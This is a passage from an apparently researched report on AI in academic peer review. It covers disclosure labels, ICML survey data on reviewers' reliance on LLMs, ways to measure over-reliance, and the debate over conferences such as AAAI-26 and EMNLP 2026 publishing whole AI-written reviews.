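The label helps readers decide how much to trust a review, but reviewers who disclose AI use lose credit for the work. They can keep the credit by not disclosing it, unless PREreview finds out, and ICML's experience suggests that some people will take that risk.

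One sign that makes PREreview investigate is a series of long reviews with the same structure, published within a short time. A mandatory form would make this sign much less useful, because everyone's reviews would have the same structure.

### Do people trust completed forms too much?

A form with an answer in every field can look like the result of a careful check, which might make people trust it too much. But a form could also make misplaced trust less likely, because a separate claim with a page reference is easier to check than a long paragraph. None of the trials described so far compared people reading the same AI assessment as a completed form and as free text, so it isn't known which effect is stronger.

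The ICML survey offers some indirect evidence. Of the reviewers who had used an LLM, 83.7% said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully, but 17.4% would not fully stand behind all the main claims in their own reviews. A few reviewers described losing some independence, and one said a model had sometimes influenced their final judgement.

Self-reports like these can be unreliable. Among LLM users, 57.2% said using an LLM had made them more confident in their evaluations, and 76.2% said it had improved their reviews. In the randomised experiments, the permissive policy had almost no effect on confidence and at most a small effect on area chairs' ratings of quality. Low compliance may explain some of this difference, but reviewers may also have overestimated the benefits.

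People don't accept everything an AI suggests. Most reviewers at ICLR left their reviews unchanged, and few respondents at AAAI-26 said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. But good oversight means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. A reviewer who adopts 30% of the correct suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones is sceptical but isn't distinguishing correct advice from wrong advice.

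Researchers could measure over-reliance by planting errors in AI assessments and randomly assigning reviewers to see the assessments as completed forms, as free text or not at all. They could then count how many of the planted errors appear in the reviewers' own reports, and how many correct criticisms the reviewers reject. The NeurIPS 2026 trial of structured guidance comes closest to this design, but its area chairs could give a high rating to a review that repeats a plausible mistake if they don't check the claim themselves.

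A conference could also hide the AI's answers until the reviewer has submitted a draft review. ARR already does this with human reviews, hiding a resubmitted paper's earlier reviews from new reviewers until they submit a draft. With AI reviews, this would make the reviewer form an opinion first and let an area chair see what changed afterwards, but the AI would not save the reviewer any time on the first draft.

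### Should AI write whole reviews?

ARR forbids reviewers to use AI for a first draft, and PREreview tells them never to give a model an entire preprint and ask it for a review. AAAI-26 gave AI a much larger role by publishing complete AI reviews, though without scores. EMNLP 2026 is testing a more cautious version, in which only authors see the AI reviews, and only after they have replied to the human ones. In a survey at ICML, 53.9% of 1,457 respondents supported some kind of trial of labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, 29.9% opposed it and 16.1% were unsure. More respondents wanted authors to be able to choose (31.7%) than wanted AI reviews for every paper (22.2%).

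The case for having AI write whole reviews rests partly on quality. King and Worthington found that AI reviews were better than those of paid experts, and they think AI could speed up publication and make reviewing less adversarial. Human reviewers are also a weak safeguard on their own. Dudík and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. Cox and colleagues, who want people to keep every decision, note that narrow software checks have found references to apparently non-existent papers in work that had already passed human review at NeurIPS and ICLR.

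Labelled AI reviews may also be easier to oversee than secret ones. When a reviewer uses AI despite a ban, the area chair does not know which model or prompt the reviewer used, and may not suspect that AI was involved. A conference that runs the system itself can record the model and prompt, test the system beforehand and correct it for everyone.

Opponents reply that a review is more than a list of faults. Some ICML respondents said that authors deserve a reader who has formed an independent opinion, and others worried that researchers would start writing papers to suit models. Reviewers also learn about their field by reviewing, and would learn less if a model did the work. And a conference can't penalise a model for a careless review the way ICML penalised careless reviewers, by rejecting their own papers. King and Worthington themselves list unclear accountability as a concern about AI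 reviews.

Better models would address only some of these objections. Among the people at ICML who explained why they had not used an LLM, 21.5% of reviewers and 23.2% of area chairs distrusted its abilities. Evidence that LLMs can review accurately could change their minds. But 11.8% of the reviewers and 22.0% of the area chairs thought people should do peer review no matter how good the models were.

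Accountability is a more practical problem, because a conference can name a person responsible for each AI review, but that person would need time to check it. When an AI gives feedback on a human review, the reviewer has already read the paper and can judge a suggestion fairly quickly. A complete AI review contains new criticisms that nobody has verified, and an area chair with 50 other reviews to read would struggle to check them. If a conference uses AI reviews to reduce the number of human reviewers per paper, fewer people could notice the AI's mistakes.
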